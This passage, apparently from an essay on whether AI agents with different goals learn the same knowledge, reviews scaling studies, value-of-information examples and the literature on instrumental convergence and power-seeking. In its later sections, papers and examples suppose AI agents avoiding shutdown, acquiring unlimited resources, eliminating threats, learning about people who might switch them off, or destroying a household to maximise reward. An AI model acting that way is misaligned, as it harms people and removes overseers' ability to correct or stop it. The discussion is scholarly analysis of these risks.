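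The theory describes a learner that always makes the best use of its capacity, which ordinary training can't guarantee. But it also predicted that a model could learn more facts if some documents were removed from its environment. Gu and colleagues removed nearly half of the biographies but kept the biographies' share of the training text the same, so each remaining one appeared more often. Accuracy over the full original set rose from almost zero to 40%. When they removed only three-eighths, accuracy stayed near zero.

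Allen-Zhu and Li found a related effect when seven-eighths of the training text was junk. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the models stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. Putting a special marker in front of every useful passage raised this to half. The models were not told what the marker meant, so they must have learned from the data that the marked passages were worth storing.

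These models learn to predict text, so the value of learning a fact depends on how often it appears. For an agent that learns from reward, a common fact may be useless and a rare one very valuable. In that case, an agent with the same capacity would learn different facts.

### More parameters or more data

A developer with a fixed amount of computation has to choose between a larger model and longer training. Training a model with p parameters on t tokens takes about 6pt arithmetic operations. With 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, for example, a developer can train a model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens or one with 200 million parameters on 5 billion tokens.

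In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 40 million and 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets, then looked for the model size that best predicted correct answers. The best size for factual questions was larger than the size usually recommended for text in general, while the best size for code was smaller, which left more of the budget for data.

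Their training text contained almost three times as much factual material as code, which could have caused the difference. To check, they varied the share of factual material from 22% to 85% and the share of code from 11% to more than 80%. Increasing the share of either raised the best model size for it, but at equal shares the factual questions still needed larger models than code did. They ran this check only at the smallest compute budget, and their labels for factual material were less reliable than those for code.

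Roberts and colleagues suggest that facts compress less well than code. A list of 1,000 unrelated five-digit serial numbers takes about 16,600 bits, and no rule makes it shorter. A list of 1,000 hourly tide heights could take as much space, but a formula with a few dozen constants reproduces it closely. Code is more like the tide heights, because one rule about loops applies to millions of programs. More examples help a model find such rules without requiring much more storage.

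The experiments support this explanation only indirectly, since they didn't measure compression. The best-performing model was larger on tests covering many programming languages than on tests of Python alone. This might be because small models have too few examples of the rarer languages to find the rules.

Two models can therefore learn different things from the same training text, with the same objective and compute. The larger model, though trained less, is likely to learn more facts, and the smaller one may be better at code.

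### What a learner can work out with limited computation

Storage limits how much a model can keep, while computation limits what it can find in the data. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) define a measure of the structure that a learner with limited computation can extract. They consider every program P that can calculate the probability of the data X within a time limit T, and choose the one that minimises

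|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, and the second term is the average number of bits needed to write out the data with the program's help. The epiplexity of the data, S_T(X), is the length of the best program. The second term then measures the part of the data that still looks random to a learner with that time limit.

A fact belongs in the program if it saves more bits than it takes up. For example, storing a 17-bit serial number gains nothing if the number appears once in the data, but saves about 150 bits if it appears ten times. So frequency matters here too, but so does the time the program has to run.

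Finzi and colleagues illustrate this with cellular automata, in which a row of black and white cells changes step by step. Each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, so eight choices of black or white specify the whole rule. The researchers trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps.

- Rule 15 produces a simple repeating pattern. The models learned it quickly, and there was little to learn.
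- Rule 30 produces rows that look random. The models made no progress, so the epiplexity was close to zero.
- Rule 54 produces patterns that travel along the row and collide in partly predictable ways. The models kept improving as training went on, and the epiplexity was high.

With enough computation, a learner could predict each of the three by storing its eight-bit rule and applying it 48 times. The models failed on rule 30 because they couldn't find and carry out this calculation, even though they had far more storage than the rule required.

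Epiplexity usually grows with computation, but it can fall. In another experiment with rule 54, some models wrote out the intermediate rows. Below a certain compute budget, these models did worse than models that predicted the final row directly. Above it, they suddenly did better, probably because they had learned to apply the basic rule step by step, and epiplexity dropped. A learner with less computation had to store more, as many separate rules about what happens when patterns collide.

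This suggests one way more compute could make agents more alike. Two agents without enough compute for the full calculation might learn different shortcuts, each suited to the cells that agent needs to predict. If both had enough, they would need only the same eight-bit rule.

Extra computation can also have the opposite effect, making different objectives lead to different knowledge. Finzi and colleagues trained two sets of models on the same chess games. One set predicted the moves and then the final position, and the other predicted the final position first. With only enough computation to learn the simplest patterns, the two sets extracted about the same amount of structure. With more, the models that began with the final position extracted more, presumably because they had to work out how the game could have reached it. After further training, they were also better at judging which side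 was ahead, though no better at chess puzzles.

### Recall of rare facts in 2026

Recall of rare facts still depends heavily on model size. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested 201 models on about 1,300 factual questions in seven tiers of obscurity. The easiest questions are about facts that even tiny models know, and many of the hardest are about the work of little-cited computer scientists. Among 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the average score, though the gain varied greatly between tiers.

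| Tier | Points gained per tenfold increase in parameters |
|---|---|
| 1 (best known) | 7 |
| 2 | 14 |
| 3 | 28 |
| 4 | 30 |
| 5 | 22 |
| 6 | 8 |
| 7 (most obscure) | 2 |

Most models have already learned the facts in the first tier, and few open-weight models are large enough to have learned many in the last two. The biggest gains are in the middle tiers, as we would expect if models add facts roughly in order of frequency as they get larger.

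Models of the same size have hardly improved at recalling facts. Across 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, scores rose by about 0.13 points a month after allowing for size, statistically indistinguishable from zero. By one estimate, the general ability that fits into a given number of parameters doubles every three and a half months. If factual recall had improved at that rate, scores would have risen by 1.3 points a month. Letting models reason before answering raised scores by 2.3 points on average, but not for the most obscure tier of facts. Reasoning seems to help a model retrieve what it has stored, but it can't supply an arbitrary fact that the model never learned.

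The method probably makes the link between model size and score look neater than it is. Li sorted the questions into tiers using six models of increasing ability, and dropped those that a weaker model answered correctly and a stronger one didn't. Li also counts refusals as failures, so a model that refuses more often can appear to know less. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 62%, below the 71% of the earlier Claude Opus 4.5, and Li attributes such declines mainly to more frequent refusals.

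### Storing a fact or looking it up

An agent that can search the web or its operator's records doesn't have to store every fact it uses. Suppose that looking up a fact takes c units of time and effort, and that the agent needs the fact in a fraction f of its decisions. Storing the fact saves an average of f × c per decision, however valuable the fact is. The code for a harbour gate may be essential once a year, but if it is in the port's records, the container agent can look it up. The maximum load of the crane is a better use of memory, because the agent needs it for every lift.

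Search works only if the records are accurate and the agent knows what to look for. An agent that doesn't know cranes can jam in frost has no reason to check the temperature. Search therefore reduces the need for individual facts more than the need for general knowledge about how they are related.

A language model usually can't search while it learns to predict text, so pretraining still rewards storing any fact that comes up often enough, even if the model can look it up later when in use. Search helps most with rare facts. Li cites a 2023 study by Mallen and colleagues in which models were unreliable on less popular facts but retrieval succeeded.

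Two agents with access to the same records could answer many of the same questions, even if they had stored quite different information. The records each agent looks up would depend on its goal.

### When scale makes agents more alike

Making two models larger can make their knowledge more alike when both have some incentive to learn the same fact but one has a weaker incentive. Suppose an operator trains one language model mostly on text about cranes and another mostly on text about fishing. The fact that the north crane jams in frost appears once in a million tokens of the crane text and once in 20 million tokens of the fishing text. If models of this size learn only facts that appear at least once in 5 million tokens, only the crane model will learn it. If both models are ten times as large, Gu and colleagues' measurements suggest that the threshold falls to about once in 70 million tokens,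 so both will learn it.

A larger model still can't learn a fact if the fishing text never mentions it and gives no clue to it. If the container agent trains only on reward and the fish never affect its work, learning about them earns it no reward, whatever its size.

Two models with high enough scores must know some of the same facts. If one model knows a share a of a set of facts and another knows a share b, they must have at least a + b − 1 in common. In Li's test, GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% and Claude Fable 5 scored 80.5%, so at least 63% of the total marks must be for answers that both got right. In the sixth tier, which covers obscure facts, GPT-5 scored 43.9% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38.0%, so they could have answered entirely different questions correctly. They probably got many of the same questions right, because some facts in the tier appear more often in text than others, but the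 scores alone don't show how many.

Developers train all of these models to predict text, and probably on much of the same text. As the models grow, they share more of the common facts and differ mainly in which rarer ones they learn. Agents trained from the start on different rewards might not follow this pattern, because few of the same facts may help them earn those rewards.

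## Whether agents with different goals would seek the same knowledge

Agents with different rewards might still need many of the same facts, because different goals often have the same means. A container agent and a fishing agent both need power, working machinery and permission to use the port. The thesis of instrumental convergence generalises from cases like this and holds that agents with different final goals will pursue many of the same means. Applied to knowledge, it gives an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

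1. Resources, survival and skill help an agent achieve most goals.
2. Getting them depends on the same facts about physics, technology and other agents.
3. Capable agents with different goals will therefore seek those facts.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) names Stephen Omohundro (2008) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) as the most prominent advocates of the instrumental convergence thesis. Both expected an agent with almost any goal to try to survive, keep that goal, improve itself and acquire resources. Gaining knowledge is part of self-improvement, and it also helps an agent do the other three.

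Bostrom's definition allows exceptions, because a convergent means only has to raise the chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". Exceptions are easy to find for knowledge. An agent with a reliable adviser can ask instead of learning, and an agent in a hurry may lose more time by learning than the knowledge would save. An agent that wants to be surprised by a novel's ending has a reason not to learn it beforehand.

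### What a forecast is worth

Suppose a shipper, a fisher and a clerk work in a harbour where the chance of a storm tomorrow is 0.3. The shipper gains 10 by sailing in calm weather and loses 20 by sailing in a storm. The fisher gains 4 in calm weather and loses 6 in a storm. Either can stay in port and gain or lose nothing. The clerk works indoors, where the weather makes no difference.

The value of information is another name for the worth of a fact to an agent, as with the two barometers earlier. For a perfect forecast it is

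Σₛ P(s) maxₐ U(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ P(s) U(a, s)

where s is the weather, a is the choice and U(a, s) is the payoff. Without a forecast, the shipper does best to sail, which is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average. With a forecast, the shipper sails only in calm weather, which is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. The forecast is therefore worth 6 to the shipper. The same calculation gives 2.8 − 1 = 1.8 for the fisher and nothing for the clerk. If the forecast costs 2, only the shipper buys it.

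All three have the same environment and access to the forecast, so the difference comes entirely from their goals. But a change in the weather can also change who buys.

| Chance of a storm | Worth to shipper | Worth to fisher | Worth to clerk | Buyers at a price of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0 | nobody |
| 0.3 | 6.0 | 1.8 | 0 | shipper |
| 0.4 | 6.0 | 2.4 | 0 | shipper and fisher |
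| 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 | nobody |

When a storm is very unlikely or almost certain, the forecast rarely changes anyone's plans. When the weather is hard to guess, both sailors want the forecast, even though their goals differ. The clerk has no reason to buy it, however uncertain the weather is.

Someone who believes in instrumental convergence could reply that the clerk probably wants money. If the shipper would pay 5 for the forecast, the clerk should buy it for 2 and sell it. This supports the first premise, since money is useful to all three. It gives less support to the second, because the clerk could sell the forecast without reading it and needs to know only that the shipper will pay 5.

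Trade therefore lets agents pursue the same resource with different knowledge. In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) describes a real economy as one where each agent looks for a specialisation that suits its beliefs and circumstances, then trades with others who have specialised differently. Shippers and fishers can both want money but learn different things to get it. They need some shared knowledge to trade, mostly about prices, agreements and each other. The facts about other agents may be the hardest ones in the second premise to do without.

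### Why most reward functions favour more options

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) prove a version of the first premise for reinforcement learning. They fix the environment, vary the reward function, and ask what the optimal policies have in common.

Suppose a boat comes to a fork where the left channel leads to one mooring and the right channel leads to two. Once it enters a channel, it can't come back. The boat maximizes its average reward over a very long time, so only its final mooring matters. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the three moorings in six ways. The best mooring is on the right in four of them, so the boat should turn right under two thirds of the assignments. The same is true for any three different rewards.

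The proof uses a swap, much like the relabelling of actions in the n log₂ m theorem. If a reward function makes left the better choice, exchanging the reward of the left mooring with that of one of the right moorings makes right better. This pairs each reward function that favours left with one that favours right, so at least half of the permutations of any reward function make right at least as good as left. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) gives the general condition, which is that two acts lead into regions the agent will not otherwise reach, and one region contains a copy of the other. Moving into the larger region then tends to be optimal.

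This result applies to agents that maximize average reward in many environments where they can die or shut down. In the video game Pac-Man, when a ghost catches the player, the game ends and the player stays in one final state. A player who stays alive can reach thousands of other states. Most reward functions on these states therefore favour avoiding the ghost, even though most are unrelated to the game's score. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) shows that this tendency gets stronger with more alternatives. In one small example, adding alternatives raises the share of permutations that favour avoiding a dead end from at least half to at least three quarters.

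Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the best reward the agent can obtain from that state onward, averaged over many reward functions. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, an agent that cares only about the long run and can choose among n final states has a power of n/(n + 1). Its power is 1/2 if it can reach only one mooring and 2/3 if it can choose between two.

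More power is not always better for a particular agent. In another example from Turner and colleagues, one action leads to a power of 3/4 and a second to a power of 2/3, but the second is optimal twice as often. The theorems also count every permutation of a reward function equally, while developers choose reward functions deliberately. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this and add that real agents usually see only part of their environment and seldom learn an optimal policy.

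### From having options to learning about them

These theorems don't cover learning. An optimal policy is already the best one for the actual environment, so an agent that has one gains nothing by learning more. Extending the theorems to learning requires the further premise that an agent can't deliberately use an option it doesn't know how to reach. Learning how to reach a place therefore adds an option, and if most reward functions favour more options, most should favour learning.

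Turner and colleagues come close to this argument in an appendix on agents that can't work out the best policy. In a harbour version of their example, two moorings lie up the left channel and three up the right, but two of those on the right are behind gates with extremely long codes. At first the boat knows nothing and steers at random. After some practice it can reach any of the three open moorings, but it has almost no chance of guessing the codes. With uniform rewards, the boat's power rises as follows.

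| What the boat knows | Moorings it can choose among | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | 0.50 |
| How to steer | 3 | 0.75 |
| How to steer, and both codes | 5 | 0.83 |

The boat gains power at each stage, but this is weaker evidence that learning is a convergent means than it seems, because the figures are averages over all reward functions and each boat has only one. In three cases out of five, a boat's favourite mooring is one of the three open ones, and the codes are of no use to it. The other two fifths of boats gain about 0.21 each, which raises the average from 0.75 to 0.83.

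Learning to steer helps almost every boat, whichever mooring it prefers. But a boat with a favourite mooring needs only one route, so two boats that can both steer may know different routes. Boats heading for the same channel take the same first turn. If every boat had to pass through one outer gate before reaching the fork, they would all need its code, even though the code is arbitrary.

The extension therefore works for general skills and for facts about places that nearly every route passes through. It doesn't work for most other facts, at least if the agent knows what it wants and where to find it. A boat that doesn't yet know its reward function has a reason to learn all five routes, like the agents that had to explore to prepare for any reward. The argument also leaves out the time and effort that learning takes.

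### Free information

Tarsney's argument about information is more direct and doesn't require one region to contain a copy of another. His agent chooses between branches of a decision tree. Each branch offers a set of lotteries, and each lottery assigns a probability to every final outcome. Tarsney models our ignorance of the agent's goal by drawing its utilities at random. He assumes that all outcomes are equally likely to have a high utility, that no set of utilities is ruled out in advance, and that the agent isn't indifferent to everything.

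Such an agent is more likely to choose a branch that offers every lottery the other branch offers and at least one more. Free information never removes a lottery, because the agent can ignore what it learns, and it often adds one. Without a forecast, the shipper can sail, with a 70% chance of a calm voyage and a 30% chance of a stormy one, or stay in port. With a forecast, the shipper can also choose to sail only in calm weather, which gives a 70% chance of a calm voyage and a 30% chance of staying in port. I. J. Good published a closely related theorem in 1966, which states that free information never has negative value to an agent that maximizes expected utility.

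Tarsney also proves the stronger result that almost every random agent strictly prefers a branch that extends the other's lotteries in every direction, and would accept some small risk to get it. Information rarely meets this condition. The shipper could already stay in port for certain without a forecast, so an agent that wants above all to stay in port has no use for one. Most agents have no reason to refuse free information, but that doesn't mean they would all give something up to get it.

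Real agents more often have to choose between two things to learn. Suppose the container agent and the fishing agent each have an hour to study either a tide table or a chart of fishing grounds. Each document makes some lotteries available that the other doesn't. Tarsney shows that no convergent goal can rank every pair of options, and that the ranking of the remaining pairs must depend on the agent's goals. If the two documents differ only in which outcomes they help with, an agent with random goals is equally likely to choose either, so two agents with independent random goals would choose the same document only half the time.

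Free information is convergent, then, but knowing this is more useful for predicting whether an agent will learn than what it will learn. Tarsney argues that convergence is more predictive for agents with a chance of absolute or near-absolute power, since such power would serve almost any goal. If he is right, two such agents would probably both study whatever could secure or threaten that power, including technology and the other agents around them, but the container agent has no chance of gaining it.

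### Worth having and worth pursuing

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow objects that something can be worth having without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help with many ends, but trying to become one takes a lot of time and usually fails. In the harbour example, the forecast would help the fisher but isn't worth its price. Some people reply that learning would have few drawbacks for a superintelligent agent. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so whether learning has few drawbacks depends on the agent's desires, which we were assumed to know nothing about.

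Gallow also draws an agent's desires at random, but these desires are about complete descriptions of the world, including what the agent chose. The agent can therefore care about how an outcome came about as well as the outcome itself, and might, for instance, prefer not to know the future. In a single decision between two acts, random desires of this kind favour each act equally often.

When decisions involve more options or several stages, Gallow finds that random agents somewhat prefer acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve their desires, and acts that lead to more choices later. The preference for more choices appears when an agent is offered a different prize each day and can take that day's prize or wait. With ten prizes and no penalty for waiting, the agent takes the first only if it is its favourite, so it waits with a probability of 90%. The same preference means that,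 in another game Gallow describes, a random agent would probably play Russian roulette instead of taking a safe option, because surviving a round leads to more choices and the safe option ends the game.

Gallow finds no general bias towards cognitive enhancement. An agent can't predict exactly what it will choose once it is cleverer, so enhancement may even leave more to chance. A forecast seems a better case for convergence, because it lets the agent choose separately for calm and stormy weather, which gives it four plans instead of two. If the agent's desires for each combination of weather, choice and whether it has seen the forecast are independent draws from the same normal distribution, it accepts a free forecast about 56% of the time.

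In Tarsney's model, no agent has a reason to refuse information. The other 44% refuse it in Gallow's model only because that model allows agents to care about whether they looked. Few trained agents seem likely to care about that. An agent rewarded for moving containers gets the same reward whether or not it checked a barometer, apart from the effect of the time spent checking, so Tarsney's model probably describes trained agents better on this point.

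In a discussion of a draft of the paper, Gallow accepted that critics should object to how desires are drawn at random, but asked what distribution they would use instead. One candidate is the distribution of goals that developers give to agents. These goals mostly concern things that people want and involve working among people, so the agents would share a good deal of knowledge about people. But they would share it because their goals are similar, so this wouldn't show that agents would converge on the same knowledge whatever their goals.

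Gallow also gives a case in which an agent that wants only paperclips should sacrifice some to avoid information. The agent will later have a chance to give one paperclip away. A predictor that is never wrong has already awarded the agent 100 paperclips if it predicted that the agent would give one away, and none otherwise. If the agent learns the prediction first, it has no reason to give anything away. The predictor will have foreseen this, so the agent ends up with nothing. If the agent sacrifices 90 paperclips to avoid learning the prediction, giving one away becomes good evidence that it has the 100, so it gives one away and ends up with 9.

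This reasoning depends on a theory of rational choice on which an agent picks the act it would be gladdest to learn it had chosen, though Gallow reports that the same points hold under the main rival theory. An agent that could commit to a plan in advance would not need to pay. The case is artificial, but it shows where the argument for free information can fail. In Tarsney's trees, the probability of each chance event is fixed in advance, whatever the agent does later. But if other agents respond to what an agent knows, or to what they expect it to do once it knows, learning a fact can leave that agent worse off.

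### Goals that are cheap, narrow or short-term

Another of Gallow's agents wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. It has no reason to seek better technology or greater intelligence, because acquiring either would delay the delivery. Three features of this goal limit what the agent would learn, and a goal can have any one of them without the others.

When a goal is easy to satisfy, an agent has little to gain from learning more. If success is worth 1, failure is worth 0, and the agent already succeeds 99% of the time, everything else it could learn is worth at most 0.01 to it. An agent maximizing its chance of success may always have something left to check, such as whether the shop is open or the road is clear. But the possible gain from checking keeps shrinking, and soon even a short delay does more harm than the check does good.

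The goal is also narrow, so few facts could change what the agent does. The clerk is indifferent to the weather for the same reason, even though the job may last for decades.

Finally, an agent may have little reason to learn if its goal is short-term. Learning a skill usually takes effort up front and helps with many later decisions. Suppose the sailors could learn to forecast storms perfectly for a one-time cost of 20. The shipper gains 6 a voyage from forecasting and recovers the cost on the fourth voyage, while the fisher gains 1.8 a voyage and recovers it on the twelfth. If each has only three voyages left, neither should learn to forecast.

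An open-ended goal can require far more knowledge than a limited goal about the same subject. An agent that wants the first thousand digits of π needs only a short program and a moment of computing time, but one that wants as many digits as possible can always use more computers. Bostrom argues that such an agent would in many situations have a reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and eliminate potential threats. It would then have to know about electricity supply, chip manufacture and the people who might switch it off, even though its goal concerns only π. The first premise is therefore much more plausible for goals that are hard to satisfy and leave time to prepare.

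### Reward is enough

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) make a related argument in *Reward is enough*, proposing that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. To minimise hunger, a squirrel has to recognise good nuts, handle them, plan where to bury them and remember the place, and it needs enough social intelligence to mislead other squirrels about where they are. A kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness would have to tell clean plates from dirty ones, remember where things go, predict mess from conversation and encourage children to make less of it.

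Silver and colleagues expect many other rewards to produce similar abilities. A squirrel that maximized its survival time or its number of offspring would still need to see, move and handle objects. They also suggest that an agent rewarded for collecting round pebbles might learn to navigate, understand the tides, persuade people to help it and set up a company. On this view, the environment matters more than the reward, because a complex world makes even a simple reward hard to maximize.

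Silver and colleagues, however, expect agents to differ in their specific knowledge. They imagine an early human born in either the Arctic or Africa. Even with the same reward, the first would need to know about polar bears, glaciers and building with ice, and the second about lions, savannah and building with mud. In other examples, what the agent does also matters. A miner needs words for the stability of rock, and a farmer needs words for the fertility of soil. They add that in a rich environment there is far more to know than any agent can store, so an agent's knowledge has to depend on its own experience. Their hypothesis is therefore consistent with agents that have much the same abilities but know very different facts.

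Glukhov denies that maximizing the reward would produce even the abilities. The kitchen robot could maximize cleanliness by destroying the utensils, the pets and the family. It would then not need to know where the plates go, though it might need to know a lot about overpowering people. The designer could prevent this by adding constraints to the reward or the kitchen, but would then be supplying much of the intelligence that the reward was meant to produce.

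Glukhov has a similar worry about using reward to explain human behaviour. He argues that a typical innovator can expect little or no financial reward. We could also count a sense of calling and personal fulfilment as rewards until the total came out positive, but then we could no longer identify what the innovator was maximizing. If we can add rewards after seeing the behaviour, the hypothesis can fit any outcome, so it doesn't predict a particular one.

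This criticism applies to explanations constructed after the fact. But Silver and colleagues accept that a suitably chosen reward could produce any behaviour, and make the stronger claim that abilities will arise from rewards nobody designed to produce them. Researchers can test this by fixing the reward and the environment before training starts. Wijmans and colleagues' navigation agents were a small test of this kind. The agents were rewarded for reaching a goal, and the blind ones showed clear signs of a map, while those with a camera did not.

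Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, agree with Silver and colleagues that a single reward is sufficient for knowledge and learning, but they reject a different part of the hypothesis. They argue that a single number can't adequately represent several conflicting objectives, and that abilities such as social intelligence and the full use of human language depend on balancing such objectives.

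A reward may be sufficient for an agent to gain some knowledge but not broad knowledge. An agent that has observed only one reward has no basis for adapting if that reward changes greatly. Vamplew and colleagues point out that an agent that receives several rewards separately can learn about each of them, even those that count little towards its current goal. Suppose the operator reported containers and fish to the container agent as two separate numbers, and told it that only containers counted for now. The agent could learn how to catch fish in case the operator changed the rule. If the operator reported only the container total, the agent would not have this reason to learn how to catch fish.

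### Agreement on abilities, domains and facts

Two agents are more likely to seek the same piece of knowledge when it serves more goals. If it is worth acquiring for a share q of all goals, two agents with independently chosen goals will both want it with probability q². This table uses invented shares to show how quickly that probability falls as knowledge becomes more specific.

| Kind of knowledge | Example | Share of goals it serves | Chance that both agents want it |
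|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | planning several steps ahead | 95% | 90% |
| Domain | electricity | 50% | 25% |
| Single fact | the north crane jams in frost | 1% | 0.01% |

The argument that agents with different goals would learn the same things is strongest for abilities. Almost any goal that takes several steps requires an agent to plan, remember and notice when something has gone wrong. But an agent whose only goal is to fetch milk has no reason to improve its planning if it already plans well enough to reach the shop.

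Whether agents with different goals would learn about the same domains depends on how ambitious the agents are. Two agents with open-ended goals would both have reasons to learn about energy, computers, money and people, because these affect how much either can do. An ambitious goal also breaks down into many smaller ones, so an agent that reliably achieved them all would begin to meet the conditions of Richens and colleagues' theorem, at least for the parts of the world those goals covered. The environment determines which domains matter, as with ice in the Arctic and mud in Africa. Trade makes agents less likely to learn about the same domains, since an agent can pay someone else to know about electricity. Limited storage can have the same effect, as it did for the drug designer and the advertiser when each had room for only two subjects.

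The argument gives little reason to expect agents with different goals to seek the same individual facts. Two agents may both study the weather, one to learn when the wind will stop the crane and the other when the fish will feed. The exceptions are facts that nearly every plan in an environment depends on, such as the code for the only gate out of the harbour. Agents with different goals would all seek that code, but agents in another harbour would have no use for it.

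The container agent and the fishing agent each have one reward, one year and a limited part of the harbour, so their goals are limited, more like delivering milk than calculating π for ever. If the operator let both agents expand their businesses indefinitely, they would have more reason to learn the same things. The knowledge they shared would probably be mostly about money, machinery and people, with very little about containers or fish.
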